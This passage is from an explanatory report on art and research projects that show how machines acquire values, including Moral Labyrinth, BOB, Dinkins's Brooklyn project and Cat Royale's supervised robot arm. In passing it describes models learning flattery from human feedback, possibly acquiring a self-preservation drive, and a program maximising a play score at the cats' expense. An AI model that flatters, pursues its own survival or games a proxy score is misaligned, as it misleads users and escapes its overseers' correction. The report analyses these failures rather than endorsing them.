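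The answers may not be very stable either. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, a 2025 article, describes models as brittle and inconsistent when values conflict in a concrete case. A model's choice in a written dilemma is also much weaker evidence of what it would do if it controlled a car than of what it would say about a crash.

### A game that tries to predict its players

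The Moral Machine collects a few clicks from each of a great many people. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, instead had ten players talk through decisions about online privacy in sessions of 84 and 126 minutes. The researchers were interested in choices that the law leaves open, where a digital assistant might need information about its user's preferences.

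The players, aged 21 to 66, formed two groups and invented their own characters. A researcher acted as game master, describing each situation and playing the other people in it. In the first scenario, what appears to be a ministry invites the characters to enter a prize draw. They can refuse, give a spare email address or hand over their full details. The game has no winners or losers. The players kept diaries of their reasons and feelings, and afterwards compared the game with their own lives. One player refused to report a scam to the police in the game, explaining that the authorities had ignored a similar report in real life.

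De Ninno and colleagues put all this into a table for each player and gave the tables to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, along with material on how anthropologists interpret people's stories. A few days later the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a bar for a half-price offer, and the model had to predict their answers.

| What the model received | Correct predictions |
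|---|---|
| Full accounts and anthropological guidance | 80% |
| Full accounts only | 70% |
| Yes-or-no versions of the game choices, with the guidance | 63% |
| Yes-or-no versions only | 41% |

Tossing a coin would get about 50% right, so the bare choices didn't help the model without guidance. People's reasons seem to have helped it much more than their choices did, which is a warning for anyone who hopes to learn a person's values from 13 clicks. But the test covered only 100 predictions, ten for each of ten players, and De Ninno and colleagues compared GPT only with other set-ups of GPT. If the players refused most of the risky offers, a program that always predicted "no" might have done nearly as well. GPT also helped to write the questions.

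Unlike the Moral Machine's papers, this small study has some evidence about whether players learned anything. One player, who had always used the university's public Wi-Fi without thinking about it, said the game had made the risks clear. Several others said it had helped them understand technical terms or reflect on their habits. But they said so in front of the researcher who had run the game, and nobody checked whether they behaved differently later.

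Predicting a person's choices is also different from knowing what she would want a machine to do for her. The player who scans the QR code may wish her phone had warned her, but a system that has learned only to predict her choices would scan it too.

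## Installations about where a machine's values come from

In her installation Moral Labyrinth, shown in various forms since 2018, the artist Sarah Newman asks whether machines should learn from what people say or from what they do. The two can conflict, as when someone scans a risky QR code and later wishes her phone had warned her. In Ian Cheng's BOB, visitors help raise an artificial creature. In Stephanie Dinkins's If We Don't, Who Will?, an AI system made pictures from stories that passers-by in Brooklyn told it. Nobody seems to have tested what visitors to any of these works understood, so the evidence is a few remarks, some reviews and figures for how many people the works reached.

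### A path made of questions

Newman's labyrinth measures five metres by five, and lines of questions on the floor mark out the path. Visitors read them as they walk. Some questions are silly, such as whether they would rather be a bug or a baby. Others are about moral risk, such as how people will know when a machine becomes sentient, or about alignment, such as whether visitors would trust a robot trained on their own behaviour. Newman told the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute that houses her group, metaLAB, that a labyrinth was ideal because a single path leads to the centre and back out. Visitors can't take a wrong turning, whatever they think of the questions. They are "not supposed to answer", she told Cannon and McDougall in *An Interdisciplinary Tangle*, whereas players of the Moral Machine had to click on an answer thirteen times.

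The first version hung on a wall in Berlin in early 2018, according to metaLAB (at) Harvard's *Moral Labyrinth*. That September, at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, visitors could walk the path or use a laptop that showed related questions and then printed a new one for them to keep. Newman also sprayed the questions in chalk on a bicycle path near Boston. For a robotics conference in Miami, she and two colleagues made a miniature labyrinth and gave people pieces of it to invite them to talk to each other.

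In *Moral Labyrinth*, their text for the Miami version, Newman and Fjeld point out that values differ across cultures, between individuals and even within one person. People also often fail to act on the values they profess. So they ask, "should these systems learn from what we say or what we do?"

### When words and deeds disagree

Suppose a television must either start another episode at eleven each night or switch itself off. For 30 nights it lets its owner choose, and on 24 of them she watches another episode. Each morning it asks her which would have been better, and on 27 mornings she says she should have gone to bed. The television then does whichever has more evidence behind it. The numbers are invented.

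| What the television learns from | For another episode | For switching off | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she did on 30 nights | 24 | 6 | Plays |
| What she said on 30 mornings | 3 | 27 | Switches off |
| Both | 27 | 33 | Switches off |
| Both, but it asked on only 10 mornings | 25 | 15 | Plays |

The owner wants the same things in the last two rows. The television behaves differently only because it asked her less often. Recording what customers do is easy, while asking them questions annoys them. A company that honestly tries to use all its evidence may therefore still give more weight to what customers do than to what they say.

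Listening only to her words wouldn't always be better. She may tell the television that she loves documentaries but fall asleep during every one. People say things to look good, or because they don't know themselves well. But what people do also depends on what is possible, and someone who eats instant noodles every night may simply be short of money. It depends on the machine too. Once the television plays the next episode automatically, its owner has to find the remote control to stop it. She may now watch on 29 nights out of 30, and the new data will seem to confirm that the television was right.

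Some evidence is hard to classify as either a statement or an action. If a user sets an eleven o'clock limit in the afternoon, she has said what she wants and also acted on it, at a time when she wasn't tired or curious about the plot. Many people would give that more weight than a click to continue at eleven. A designer who agrees has judged which version of her should be in charge, and more data can't settle that question.

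A visitor to the labyrinth has to work all this out for herself, because she sees no consequences along the path. She can answer "neither", but if she doesn't already know that machines can learn from examples of human behaviour, she may think the question is about hypocrisy. Newman might not mind, since she also invites people in her text to become more honest and humble.

Harvard Gazette's *‘Error’ brings opportunity to metaLAB* (2018) reports two visitors' reactions to the labyrinth in Linz. Nicoleta Tudor, from Romania, said that it led her to question her own values and that she would remember it for a long time. The American ambassador to Austria called it a "transcendent experience". His embassy had supported metaLAB's visit, and metaLAB and the Gazette are both part of Harvard. About 100,000 people came to the festival, but the article doesn't give a figure for the labyrinth.

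In metaLAB (at) Harvard's 2019 catalogue *AI + Art*, Newman calls the public response "enthusiastic" and counts more than 45 exhibitions of ten projects in 11 countries. One project is a room that plays a laugh track when an algorithm classifies the conversation as funny. By late 2020 the programme had grown to 18 installations and 55 exhibitions, according to Harvard Gazette's *Imagine a world in which AI is in your home, at work* (2020). This evidence shows the programme's reach, not what visitors took from it.

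The most promising material for a study may come from an online workshop that Newman held during the pandemic, where people from several countries wrote new questions for the labyrinth. She noticed that many were about public health and social justice. A researcher could count how many were about where a machine's values come from, and check whether the people who wrote those questions understood that a machine might learn from the wrong evidence.

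### How language models acquire values

A language model begins with pretraining, in which a program adjusts the model's parameters until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The collection includes sermons, insults, court records and love letters, so the model learns how people describe both their values and their actions. At this stage it has no settled character and can continue a kind letter or a threatening one.

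The language model's developers then train it to behave more consistently. People compare two of its answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and scores new answers, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. An AI system can also compare the answers, often by following written principles about matters such as honesty and dangerous requests. Developers also train the model on example conversations to imitate and on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test.

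In this feedback, too, what people choose can differ from what they say they want. Someone who shows a model her poem may ask for honest criticism and then choose the answer that calls it deeply moving. If enough people do this, the model learns to flatter. A written principle against flattery counters this, because it records what people say they want when their own poems aren't being judged. Developers use both kinds of evidence and, like the television's maker, have to decide how much each should count.

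Newman's question suits today's models, even though she first posed it before most people had used one. Her text is less accurate in saying that people will need to "program" machines with values. A developer can write a rule about honesty but can't write honesty directly into a model's parameters, and training may produce something slightly different from the rule. The "we" in the question is also too broad. Anyone who has written online may have contributed to pretraining, but a company chooses the text, instructs the people who compare answers and usually writes the principles.

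### A creature with many parents

BOB, short for Bag of Beliefs, is a red, snake-like creature with a changing number of heads. In early 2019 it appeared on a twelve-foot-high screen at the Gladstone Gallery in New York. Cheng used a program that generated BOB's movements live, even when the gallery was closed, instead of animating them in advance.

Cheng had shown an earlier BOB in London but decided it lacked half a brain, as he explains in Armstrong's *‘There’s Something Maniacal About Basic Desires’* (2019). He says people recognise an apple because they are hungry and want to do something with it. To give BOB motives, he added a "Congress of Demons", a set of small programs, each with one aim. An eater demon looks for food, a flight demon gets BOB away from threats, and an explorer demon heads for things that BOB has no beliefs about. Every few seconds they compete for control of BOB's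 body. The winner treats each object as a help, an obstacle or an irrelevance, so while the eater demon is in charge, a plate matters only if it leads to food or gets in the way.

Another part of the program forms BOB's beliefs by inferring rules from what it senses. The gallery's description, in NY Art Beat's *Ian Cheng “BOB”*, equates progress with minimal surprise. Surprise here is the gap between what the demon's aim requires BOB to believe and what BOB perceives. A large gap upsets BOB, and the program revises its rules. In Yerebakan's (2019) interview, *Ian Cheng with Osman Can Yerebakan*, Cheng compares this to approaching a vending machine when hungry. Finding the machine empty is upsetting, and if snakes came out, one would have to rethink vending machines.

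A much simpler program than Cheng's could revise a belief by counting. Suppose BOB worked this way and had eaten ten starfish, nine of them harmless. It would put the chance that the next one is safe at 90%. If the next one hurt it, the estimate would fall to nine in eleven, or 82%. After three more harmful starfish, it would be nine in fourteen, or 64%, and the flight demon would be more likely to take over when another starfish appeared.

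A creature built only to avoid surprise could sit in an empty corner for ever. The demons prevent that, because the eater demon isn't getting food there. But avoiding surprise can still preserve a false belief. According to the gallery's description, BOB may settle for a bad first impression to escape chaos now, and so face more surprise later. People do this too. Cheng traces his deep fear of snakes to a baby snake that latched on to his finger in a pet shop when he was a child.

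Visitors teach BOB through a phone app. A visitor chooses an offering, such as a mushroom, a starfish or a bomb, and uses two sliders to set how lucky or cursed and how orderly or chaotic it is. She then captions it by joining ready-made phrases into a sentence such as "Starfish is never dangerous". Cheng calls this caption a "parental lesson" in *BOB Shrine*, the app's description. Over time the program decides whether to trust her. Cheng told Yerebakan that trusted lessons join the congress as "angels" and compete with the demons. To be trusted, her advice must be consistent and must not have led to death, pain or an upsetting surprise. He expected some visitors to let BOB do whatever it liked and others to shelter it, and he hoped a few would give it a good balance of danger and comfort.

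BOB's values come partly from its designer, who built in the demons, and partly from visitors whose advice has worked. This is a believable picture of an upbringing, except that BOB keeps any lesson that turns out well for it, whether or not the lesson is kind. Cheng says that BOB can't model other minds and that the worst it can do is destroy its own life. Its parents therefore never have to get it to care about somebody else, which is the hardest part of raising a child.

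Critics found it hard to tell whether BOB was learning. Artnet News' *Artist Ian Cheng Has Created an AI Creature Named ‘BOB.’* describes feeding BOB by phone for several days while the critic's reputation with it stayed at 2.5 out of 5. The choices were so repetitive that the critic couldn't work out what they were supposed to teach BOB. Scott (2019), in the New Yorker notice *Goings on About Town*, asks whether BOB has learned anything and answers, "Hard to tell, but thrilling to ponder."

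In *Ian Cheng*, Laddaga (2019) describes learning something about himself from BOB. He offered it a few starfish and expected it to take them at once. When nothing happened, he began to wonder if he had done something inappropriate, and he posted increasingly desperate offerings. That night the app notified him that BOB had accepted them, and he felt relieved. It reminded him of waiting for likes on Facebook. BOB's unpredictable attention changed Laddaga's behaviour in one visit, but it is unclear whether he changed BOB's.

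Visitors could have learned more about how BOB's values formed if they had seen one of their lessons lead to an action. An on-screen list showed what BOB did and which offerings it received, but apparently not why it acted. If the list had shown that BOB left a bomb alone because of Alina's caption, she could have compared the result with what she meant to teach.

BOB also gives a misleading idea of when a language model learns. Visitors taught BOB throughout the show, but a language model's parameters usually stay the same while people talk to it. The model can use what someone said earlier, or notes from previous conversations, but a user's correction doesn't normally change how it responds to other people. Its developers may train a later version on conversations they have collected.

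Cheng expected lifelike AI to begin with animal drives. He told Armstrong that anyone who builds it would have to pass through a "chimpanzee level" of threat, territory and status before the AI could learn to cooperate, and that they had "better get through it fast". Developers of language models instead started with human writing and didn't program in hunger or territoriality. The models could still be harmful, because they could develop one of Omohundro's basic drives, such as self-preservation, or pick it up from the many characters in the training text who want to survive.

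### Stories from passers-by

Dinkins's project instead had the public supply the material a machine learns from. Her laboratory was a bright yellow shipping container on a plaza in downtown Brooklyn. It opened in June 2025 and closed on 2 November after an extension, according to *If We Don’t, Who Will?*, a page by More Art, which commissioned it. Passers-by could tell a story through an app or sit down inside with an artist. An AI system turned the stories into pictures shown on the container's outer screens.

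Dinkins had already run into the problem of unsuitable data in Not the Only One, a talking artwork based on interviews with three women in her family. The interviews alone weren't enough to build it, and the larger collections of language she found were full of stereotypes, so she made her own tiny collection of 40,000 lines. In Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, she calls the result "very wonky" and says it sometimes replies with non sequiturs. She prefers this to setting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty". Developers of language models have mostly done the opposite, using vast amounts of text to make a model fluent and then trying to train away the worst of what it learned.

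In Brooklyn, Dinkins used a customised version of an existing open-source image model. She says in Stony Brook University's *If We Don’t, Who Will?* (2025) that almost anything she enters produces a white person unless she works hard on the wording and adjusts the model. She therefore combines descriptions, such as "black, brown, peach", and has consulted cosmetics databases to learn how people describe skin. Arte Fuse's *Building on What We Have*, a review by a curator, reports that she also adapted the system to recognise African American English and fed it photographs of Black life by Roy DeCarava. Visitors saw pictures from the adjusted system, so they may never have noticed the model's default, whereas ImageNet Roulette showed people the labels a machine had learned to give them from a dataset.

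Visitors' stories affected the pictures, but a story can do that without changing the model. If a man describes his grandmother's kitchen in Port-au-Prince, his words guide the image the system makes for him. The model's parameters stay the same unless somebody trains it further. If nobody does, the next visitor who enters "my grandmother's kitchen" gets the kind of picture she would have got if he had never visited.

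Dinkins (2025) told contributors in *FAQs and Glossary* that their stories would join a shared collection that "helps train experimental AI models". In October 2025, however, Stony Brook University reported that she and her colleagues were only beginning to turn the stories into an open dataset, which might eventually influence how models learn. In Scientific American's March 2026 issue, she still describes the next step as making a dataset to fine-tune other systems, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The documented changes to the model are her own, though she may have run small experiments that nobody reported.

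She could have tested whether the stories had changed the model by entering the same hundred short descriptions in June and again in November, with the same settings, and comparing the people in the pictures. But any difference might have come from adjustments she made to the system in between.

Even a large collection of stories would be small compared with pretraining data. A thousand 200-word stories total 200,000 words, or one five-millionth of a trillion-word collection. They would probably make no noticeable difference if mixed into it. Fine-tuning can give them much more influence, because training then concentrates on them. But an image model learns what people look like mainly from captioned pictures, so stories without photographs would be more useful for training a language model.

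The project describes pretraining quite accurately, since what a model treats as a normal person depends heavily on whose pictures and words its developers collected. It explains values less completely, because later stages of training also shape them. A model could learn a great deal about life in Brooklyn from these stories and still get its idea of a good answer from people who have never been there. It could also know a community well without serving it, just as the machine in Universal Paperclips understood its supervisors without sharing their aims.

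That autumn, More Art held a panel that took up this worry. In the transcript, *Listen* (2025), the artist Idris Brewster asks whether those who build these systems deserve such gifts. He had just met researchers who seemed to him thirsty for data, and he fears models that can imitate Black speech without benefiting Black people. Dinkins replies, "I don't think they deserve it, but I think I deserve it." She has to live with the technology either way, and she believes it won't learn about people like her unless they teach it. She also admits she keeps changing her mind about whether to give the stories away. Brewster's objection seems strongest for an open dataset, since anyone can use it, including companies the contributors would have refused.

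There is little evidence of how visitors responded. More Art's press release *Stephanie Dinkins* (2025) mentions more than 10,000 spectators a year, but for the organisation's whole programme. The panel's moderator, Nzinga Simmons, found the questions in the container poetic and compared the mixture of stories and images to jazz. She also said that the picture outside leaves people wondering how their own story fits into it. Simmons had spent the summer working for More Art, so passers-by who knew less about the project were probably at least as puzzled. Dinkins wanted to show people how the data they feed into AI shapes it. An artist in the container could have checked whether contributors understood this by asking each one if her story would change the next person's picture. The right answer was probably no, at least until someone trained a model on the collection.

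## Cat Royale: a robot playing with cats under human supervision

Cat Royale is a 2023 artwork in which a robot arm played with three cats while a program tried to learn which games each of them liked. People scored the cats' reactions and fed the scores into the program, so the cats affected which game it suggested next, whereas Dinkins's storytellers in Brooklyn probably didn't change the next person's picture. The people who scored the cats' reactions also decided whether each game went ahead, and one of them could stop the arm at any moment. They worked behind a one-way mirror, where viewers hardly saw them.

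### Three cats and an arm

The British artists' group Blast Theory made *Cat Royale* for the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub, a research programme that wanted the public to think about trusting machines that act on their own. The artists began by trying out various robots. *How Artists Improvise and Provoke Robotics* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) reports that they only thought of cats about nine months into the project.

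The three cats were Ghostbuster, a Siamese, and his offspring, Pumpkin and Clover. For twelve days they spent two three-hour sessions a day in a room that the artists had built in their studio. The room had carpet on every surface, high walkways, dens and a drinking fountain. The artists called it a utopia for cats and hoped viewers would question whether it was. A robot arm in the middle could reach 76 centimetres and lift half a kilogram. It dangled feathers, dragged a toy mouse, dropped balls down a tube and gave the cats snacks. It offered more than 500 games of over 50 kinds in total.

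### How one game led to the next

At the start of each day, the Cat Welfare Officer, who had a postgraduate qualification in animal behaviour, assessed the cats using the Cat Stress Score. This is a seven-point scale from "fully relaxed" to "terrified", based on features such as the ears, tail and pupils. She then used the assessment to give each cat a percentage score for happiness.

*Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) describes how games were chosen and scored. About six minutes after a game ended, a program called the decision engine proposed another for a particular cat. If the directing artist accepted it, an operator started the arm, which picked a toy off a rack, moved it in a way the team had programmed and put it back. The artists then scored each cat's engagement on the Participation in Play scale, which specialists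 in cat behaviour had developed. Scores ranged from 0, for a cat that showed no interest or retreated, to 5, for one that played enthusiastically and moved around. The decision engine stored each score with the names of the game and the cat, and used it to choose later games.

On the ninth afternoon the engine proposed a helicopter game for Ghostbuster, with a small feathered propeller on a string. Pumpkin pounced first. Ghostbuster watched for a while, then chased the toy and jumped at it, while Clover stayed in a den under the ceiling. The game lasted about six minutes, and Ghostbuster's happiness score went up by 3%.

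In the first days the engine had few scores to go on, so it mostly tried games at random. Later it increasingly repeated games that had scored well. A weakness of this method is that a game that scored badly because the cat was sleepy might not be tried again.

The artists had hoped to automate more of the work. Volunteers labelled 7,353 video clips to train a computer vision program that told the cats apart and located them, but people still had to judge how the cats were playing. *Cat Royale Comprehensive Dataset* (2026), a paper about the footage, reports that the artists "largely improvised the role of AI" by watching and stepping in.

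It is unclear how much the engine learned. *Cat Royale*, an account by World Science Festival Brisbane, which first showed the work, reports that the AI learned to focus on games the cats loved. Schneiders and colleagues are more cautious, suggesting only that a future robot may be able to learn individual cats' preferences. The engine's makers designed it to repeat high-scoring games, so that repetition doesn't show it had learned what the cats liked. It also tried each kind of game only about ten times on average. A fair test would have mixed random games with the high-scoring ones until the last day and compared the scores.

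### When the highest score isn't best for the cat

The team disagreed about the play score, which served as a proxy for happiness. Benford, Schneiders and colleagues (2024) recall in *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* that the artists liked the idea of a machine measuring happiness because it would provoke viewers. The computer scientists wanted something they could easily build, and the animal researchers doubted that such a simple notion of happiness was scientifically valid. They settled on treating the play scale as the AI's own measure of happiness. The AI's task was to make the cats happy by playing with them, so it counted cats as happy when they played.

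Clover may have been content in her den while Ghostbuster chased the helicopter, but a cat who only watches gets a low score. The score may also be high for a cat who is frustrated because she keeps lunging at a toy she can never catch. It covers only the game, not how the cat feels an hour later.

Treats show the problem most clearly. Take an example with invented numbers, in which the robot has time for six activities in a session. Each time, it can offer Clover a meat stick, which always scores 5, or a feather game, which always scores 4. Suppose a vet could also rate how much good each activity does her. Every feather game rates 3. The first meat stick rates 4, the second rates 1, and each one after that rates −2 because it does harm.

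| Session | Total play score | Good done to Clover |
|---|---|---|
| Six meat sticks | 30 | −3 |
| Two meat sticks, four feather games | 26 | 17 |
| One meat stick, five feather games | 25 | 19 |
| Six feather games | 24 | 18 |

A program that maximised the play score would choose the session with six meat sticks, the only one here that leaves Clover worse off. The artists could prevent this by refusing treats, as they did in one log entry when they turned down a meat stick for Clover because she had "received enough treats this session". If they allowed her two per session, the program's best remaining option would be the session in the second row, which is nearly as good for her as the one in the third. They could set this limit without the vet's numbers, as long as they knew that a third treat was too many.

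But refusing a treat doesn't correct the score. Meat sticks would still average 5, so the program would probably propose one again in the next session, and somebody would have to be there to refuse it. Schneiders and colleagues point out that a rejected game also produces no new data, which can distort later proposals.

The artists rejected 226 proposals over the twelve days, or roughly three in ten if about 500 games went ahead. They rejected some because the same game had been played too recently, others because a kicking toy tended to "break" the arm or because a ball had blocked the tube that the game needed. The artists also asked for a game of their own choice 17 times, for example when they noticed Clover looking at the ball run. They were making a film as well, and wanted games that would be exciting to watch.

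A better way of scoring what the cats liked would not have answered the question that interested the artists most. In a short magazine piece, also called *Cat Royale* (2024), they and their research partners ask whether it would be good for the cats, or for people, if AI learned to satisfy every desire all the time. Matt Adams, one of the artists, suspects it wouldn't. He told the Brisbane festival that satisfaction doesn't last as long when desires are met so quickly.

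### The people behind the mirror

The arm moved only while the operator held down a button, known as a dead man's switch. An ordinary stop button works if somebody notices the danger and reaches it in time, but a dead man's switch also stops the machine if the operator faints or walks away. The operator could overrule both the decision engine and the artists. The operator also had a separate emergency button that cut the power, but nobody had to use it to keep the cats safe.

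*Tangles* (2025), a study of collisions with robots, explains that the welfare officer recorded each cat's stress every 15 minutes and could require the team to withdraw the cats. She also controlled their food, water, warmth and light, which were not the AI's responsibility. Her stress scores were a useful check because they were separate from the play scores the engine used to make its choices. If a game had both excited and frightened the cats, her scores might have shown it. She discussed her observations with the team at a daily meeting and never had to interrupt a game.

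*Cat Royale* (Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cats' owner, Ed, lived at the studio for 17 days. The first five days gave the cats time to settle in. Ed knew his cats better than anyone else there, and he too could have them taken out. Blast Theory adds that senior staff from the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, supervised throughout.

Viewers saw very little of this supervision. Eight cameras filmed the room, and a television vision mixer chose the best angle and added captions, such as one about a 2% rise in Pumpkin's happiness. The team designed the robot to look as if it were handling the cats by itself. Benford, Garrett and colleagues compare this with "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person does part of what a machine appears to do. Researchers normally use this method to test early designs, but Cat Royale relied on hidden staff in the finished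 work.

Blast Theory openly explains the switch and the human approval of each game on its website, and Science Gallery London's *Cat Royale*, a web page about the London showing, mentions human observers. But Blast Theory asked people whether they would trust a robot to care for their pet, and the robot they saw on screen had at least three people on duty. The twelve days are reasonable evidence that such a team can keep three cats safe around a small robot arm, but hardly any evidence about an arm left alone with a cat while the cat's owner is at work.

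### Two breakdowns

On the third day the engine suggested a feather boa for Pumpkin, which had received the top score when Pumpkin played with it the day before. As the arm swung, the boa caught on a tube of the ball run. If the arm had kept going, it could have broken the tube, and the pieces might have hit the cats. The operator let go of the button and the arm stopped. The operator then freed the boa using six on-screen sliders, one for each joint. After the session the team shortened the stick. The engine could not have predicted the problem from the play scores, since Pumpkin had enjoyed the earlier game and it had gone smoothly.

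A week later, Clover discovered that she could overpower the arm by pulling a toy from a particular angle while the arm's last section was vertical. The joint gave way and dropped, and an error message appeared in the control room. The operator briefly lost control, because none of the joints would move until the error had been dealt with. Clover kept pulling and eventually tore off the orange bird she wanted. As she dragged it away, its string caught on the drinking fountain and tipped it over.

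The dead man's switch controlled only the arm, so it could not stop the cat. The team had chosen a weak arm so that it couldn't hurt the animals, which probably helped Clover win. The game was a failure as robotics, but it may have been one of Clover's best. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that catching the toy and carrying it off satisfied her urge to hunt and was good for her.

### Why the room and the staff mattered

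Schneiders and colleagues conclude from episodes like these that the world around the robot matters as much as the design of the robot and its games. The food and litter trays were out of the arm's reach. The walkways let a cat watch from above and decide whether to come down. Magnetic racks kept the toys away from the cats between games, and hatches let staff reach in without letting the cats out. The toys also made the robot safer, because they were soft and drew the cats' claws away from the arm. The team chose three cats that looked very different from each other, which made it easier for the vision program to tell them apart.

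According to the University of Nottingham's 2024 statement *cats purrfectly demonstrate what it takes to trust robots*, people who want a robot to look after their loved ones will probably have to redesign their homes. The artists could start with an empty room, but most people would have to adapt a home that is already furnished.

Schneiders and colleagues disagree that the staff only filled gaps until better AI arrives. They want designers to keep people involved, perhaps by letting owners rate their own cats' games, because handing everything over to machines might weaken the bond between people and their animals. That seems sensible for play, which owners enjoy too, but it is a view about what people should want from such machines. Cat Royale can show that this robot needed an operator, but not that a more capable robot would need one.

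The evidence comes from the team's own field notes, design documents and video, especially from the two robot operators and the lead artist. It is good evidence of what broke and who fixed it, because the notes record events to the minute and come from people who were there. It is much weaker evidence of whether the cats were happy. The team, Ed and the welfare officer all thought the cats enjoyed the play, but Schneiders and colleagues stress that no scientific analysis supports this. The cats did wait outside the door to be let in, which is encouraging, but they may have had other reasons, such as the meat sticks inside.

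Nobody compared the robot with a person waving the same feather, or the twelve days with twelve ordinary days at home. Researchers have since turned the footage into a dataset, described on Somabotics' project page *Cat Royale & Comprehensive Dataset (CRCD)*. Outside specialists could still check some of the findings by rating the cats' behaviour from such footage without knowing what the team had concluded.

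### The risk to the cats

Cat Royale was itself morally risky, because the artists put three cats, who couldn't consent, in a room with a robot, partly to make people think about AI. Few people doubt that cats can suffer, but it was hard to tell whether these cats were suffering and whether an artwork justified the risk.

The University of Nottingham's ethics review took eighteen months and involved three boards. The first, which oversees all the university's research on animals, rejected the initial application because it had "no clear experimental design". An adviser also said that the project was supposed to be about the cats' welfare but seemed to be about the public's mixed feelings towards automation. The team rewrote its aims and explained that it was making an artwork and developing a technology, not running an experiment on cats. The board then let the project continue.

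The computer science board worried that people might see the work as forcing AI on animals without their consent, and conclude that humans were next. The veterinary school's board asked practical questions, such as how much time the cats would have to settle in and how well trained the welfare officer was. It also wanted the team to call the work a "one-off exercise" whose results don't apply to other cats.

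The hardest question was whether the cats should be free to leave the room. Ed had consented on their behalf, and they could consent to each game, in a sense, by approaching the robot or staying away, but they couldn't get out. Everyone agreed that a frightened cat should come out at once, but they found it harder to decide about a bored one. A cat flap would have been dangerous because it would have led to a dark, narrow space full of cables, near a street door that somebody might leave open. The team also wanted to keep the artwork running. The door stayed shut for three hours at a time, and a bored cat had to rely on Ed or the welfare officer to notice and to think it mattered. A second safe room would have removed the danger, but not the problem of filming cats who had left. Benford, Schneiders and colleagues, who include the artists, admit that they never fully resolved this tension.

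They also admit that they never told the boards the artistic reason for choosing cats. The artists hoped that animals that seemed both cute and independent would make viewers slightly uncomfortable. The team thought this reason was outside the boards' remit, or perhaps feared it would confuse matters further. But it was relevant, because the boards were weighing risk to animals against benefit to people, and the discomfort was part of the intended benefit.

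The team found it easier to identify and reduce possible harms than to demonstrate benefits. A weak robot arm and an attentive operator made an injury unlikely, but no similar precaution could ensure that viewers would think harder about AI. The ethical case for the work depends partly on what viewers took from it, because if they only enjoyed some cat videos, the cats ran a small risk for entertainment.

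### An "ecosystem of trust"

Two years later, in *Charting the Ecosystem of Trust in Cat Royale*, the team mapped what had gone into making the robot trustworthy (Benford, Barnard and colleagues, 2025). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone or something else does, and trustworthiness as whatever makes that willingness reasonable. They arrange the people and things involved in five concentric layers and give each layer a general name so that other projects can use the scheme.

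| Layer in Cat Royale | Some of what it contained | General name |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Cats, arm, toys, cameras | Personal workspace |
| Control room | Operator, artist, welfare officer, vision mixer | Orchestration |
| Artists' studio | Locked doors, daily review meeting, a "toy wrangler" who maintained the toys | Wider workplace |
| Development and advisory team | Programmers, vet, RSPCA, ethics boards, public panel | Organisational culture |
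| Audiences | Gallery visitors, press, social media, other researchers | Public sphere |

The map is a useful reminder that a safe robot takes more than good engineering. For example, it includes the cleaners and the people who kept strangers out of the studio. Benford, Barnard and colleagues say that it isn't a recipe. It couldn't be one, because it lists everything present in a single project that ended safely, and so can't show which parts were necessary. The boa might have brought the tube down if the operator hadn't been there, but the cats would presumably have been just as safe without the press agency, which helped to draw up a crisis plan in case a cat got hurt or people turned hostile on social media.

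By including the press agency, the map also mixes trustworthiness with trust, which its makers had carefully distinguished. The operator made the robot more trustworthy, while a communications plan mainly affects whether people trust it. A company could communicate very well and still neglect to make its robot trustworthy.

### What is known about the public

Cat Royale reached many people, and plenty of them liked it. Blast Theory puts the audience at over 400,000 in Brisbane, where the work was on show in Queen Street Mall, in the city centre. The group doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure or how long people stayed. An edited film of seven or eight hours then went to London, Cardiff, Taipei and Warsaw. Schneiders and colleagues also report tens of thousands of views and thousands of likes on YouTube. The work won a People's Voice prize at the 2024 Webby Awards.

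The artists answered many questions in the online comments, and Benford, Schneiders and colleagues saw no sign there of the backlash that the ethics boards had feared. But people who comment on cat videos aren't representative of the public, and the lack of a backlash doesn't show what viewers understood. Some might have objected more if they had known that the cats couldn't leave.

A panel of 15 members of the public met five times while the team was developing the work. They discussed what a utopia for cats would look like and how to present the happiness scores and the robot's decisions. The panel gave outsiders some influence over the design, but its views aren't evidence of how the audience responded, because its members knew far more about the project than somebody who came across it while shopping.

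Questionnaires could provide better evidence. Blast Theory invited visitors in Brisbane and online viewers to fill one in. Science Gallery London invited its visitors to take a survey by Kate Devlin, who studies AI and society at King's College London. She asked how they felt about AI providing care at home. Neither Blast Theory's page nor the gallery's gives any results.

According to Adams and colleagues, a systematic analysis of the audience's response was still under way in 2025. *Provoking Public Reflection on Robotics and AI through Cat Royale, an Artistic Installation*, by Schneiders, Devlin and three colleagues, was presented at the 2026 Conference on Creativity and Cognition in July and is listed in its proceedings.

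A survey like Devlin's can show how willing visitors are to accept automated care, but if they answered only once, it can't show whether the film changed their minds. The results also depend on who chose to take part and what they think they saw. One visitor may trust the robot because the cats looked relaxed, then change her mind when she learns that somebody held a button the whole time, while another may trust it only because of that person. Both would give the same answer, so asking visitors who had been in control would make their answers about trust much easier to interpret.

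## Works that let visitors try a working model

Viewers of Cat Royale could hardly tell which decisions came from the program and which from the people behind the mirror. In some other works, a trained model responds to a visitor's own face, body or drawing without human intervention. If the model mislabels a visitor as a flight attendant, the error comes from the model, and she can put on a hat and try again. But the artists decide which model she uses, what answers it can give and what counts as winning, and these choices affect the result more than she may realise.

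### How ImageNet Roulette labelled people

In September 2019, people on Twitter began posting photographs of themselves with odd labels from ImageNet Roulette, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, reports getting both "psycholinguist" and "a person of no influence".

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. Researchers have used it since 2009 to train and compare programs that recognise objects, but it also had more than 2,800 categories for people. *Excavating AI*, the essay that accompanied the project, explains that Crawford and Paglen wanted to see what would happen if they trained a model on those categories alone.

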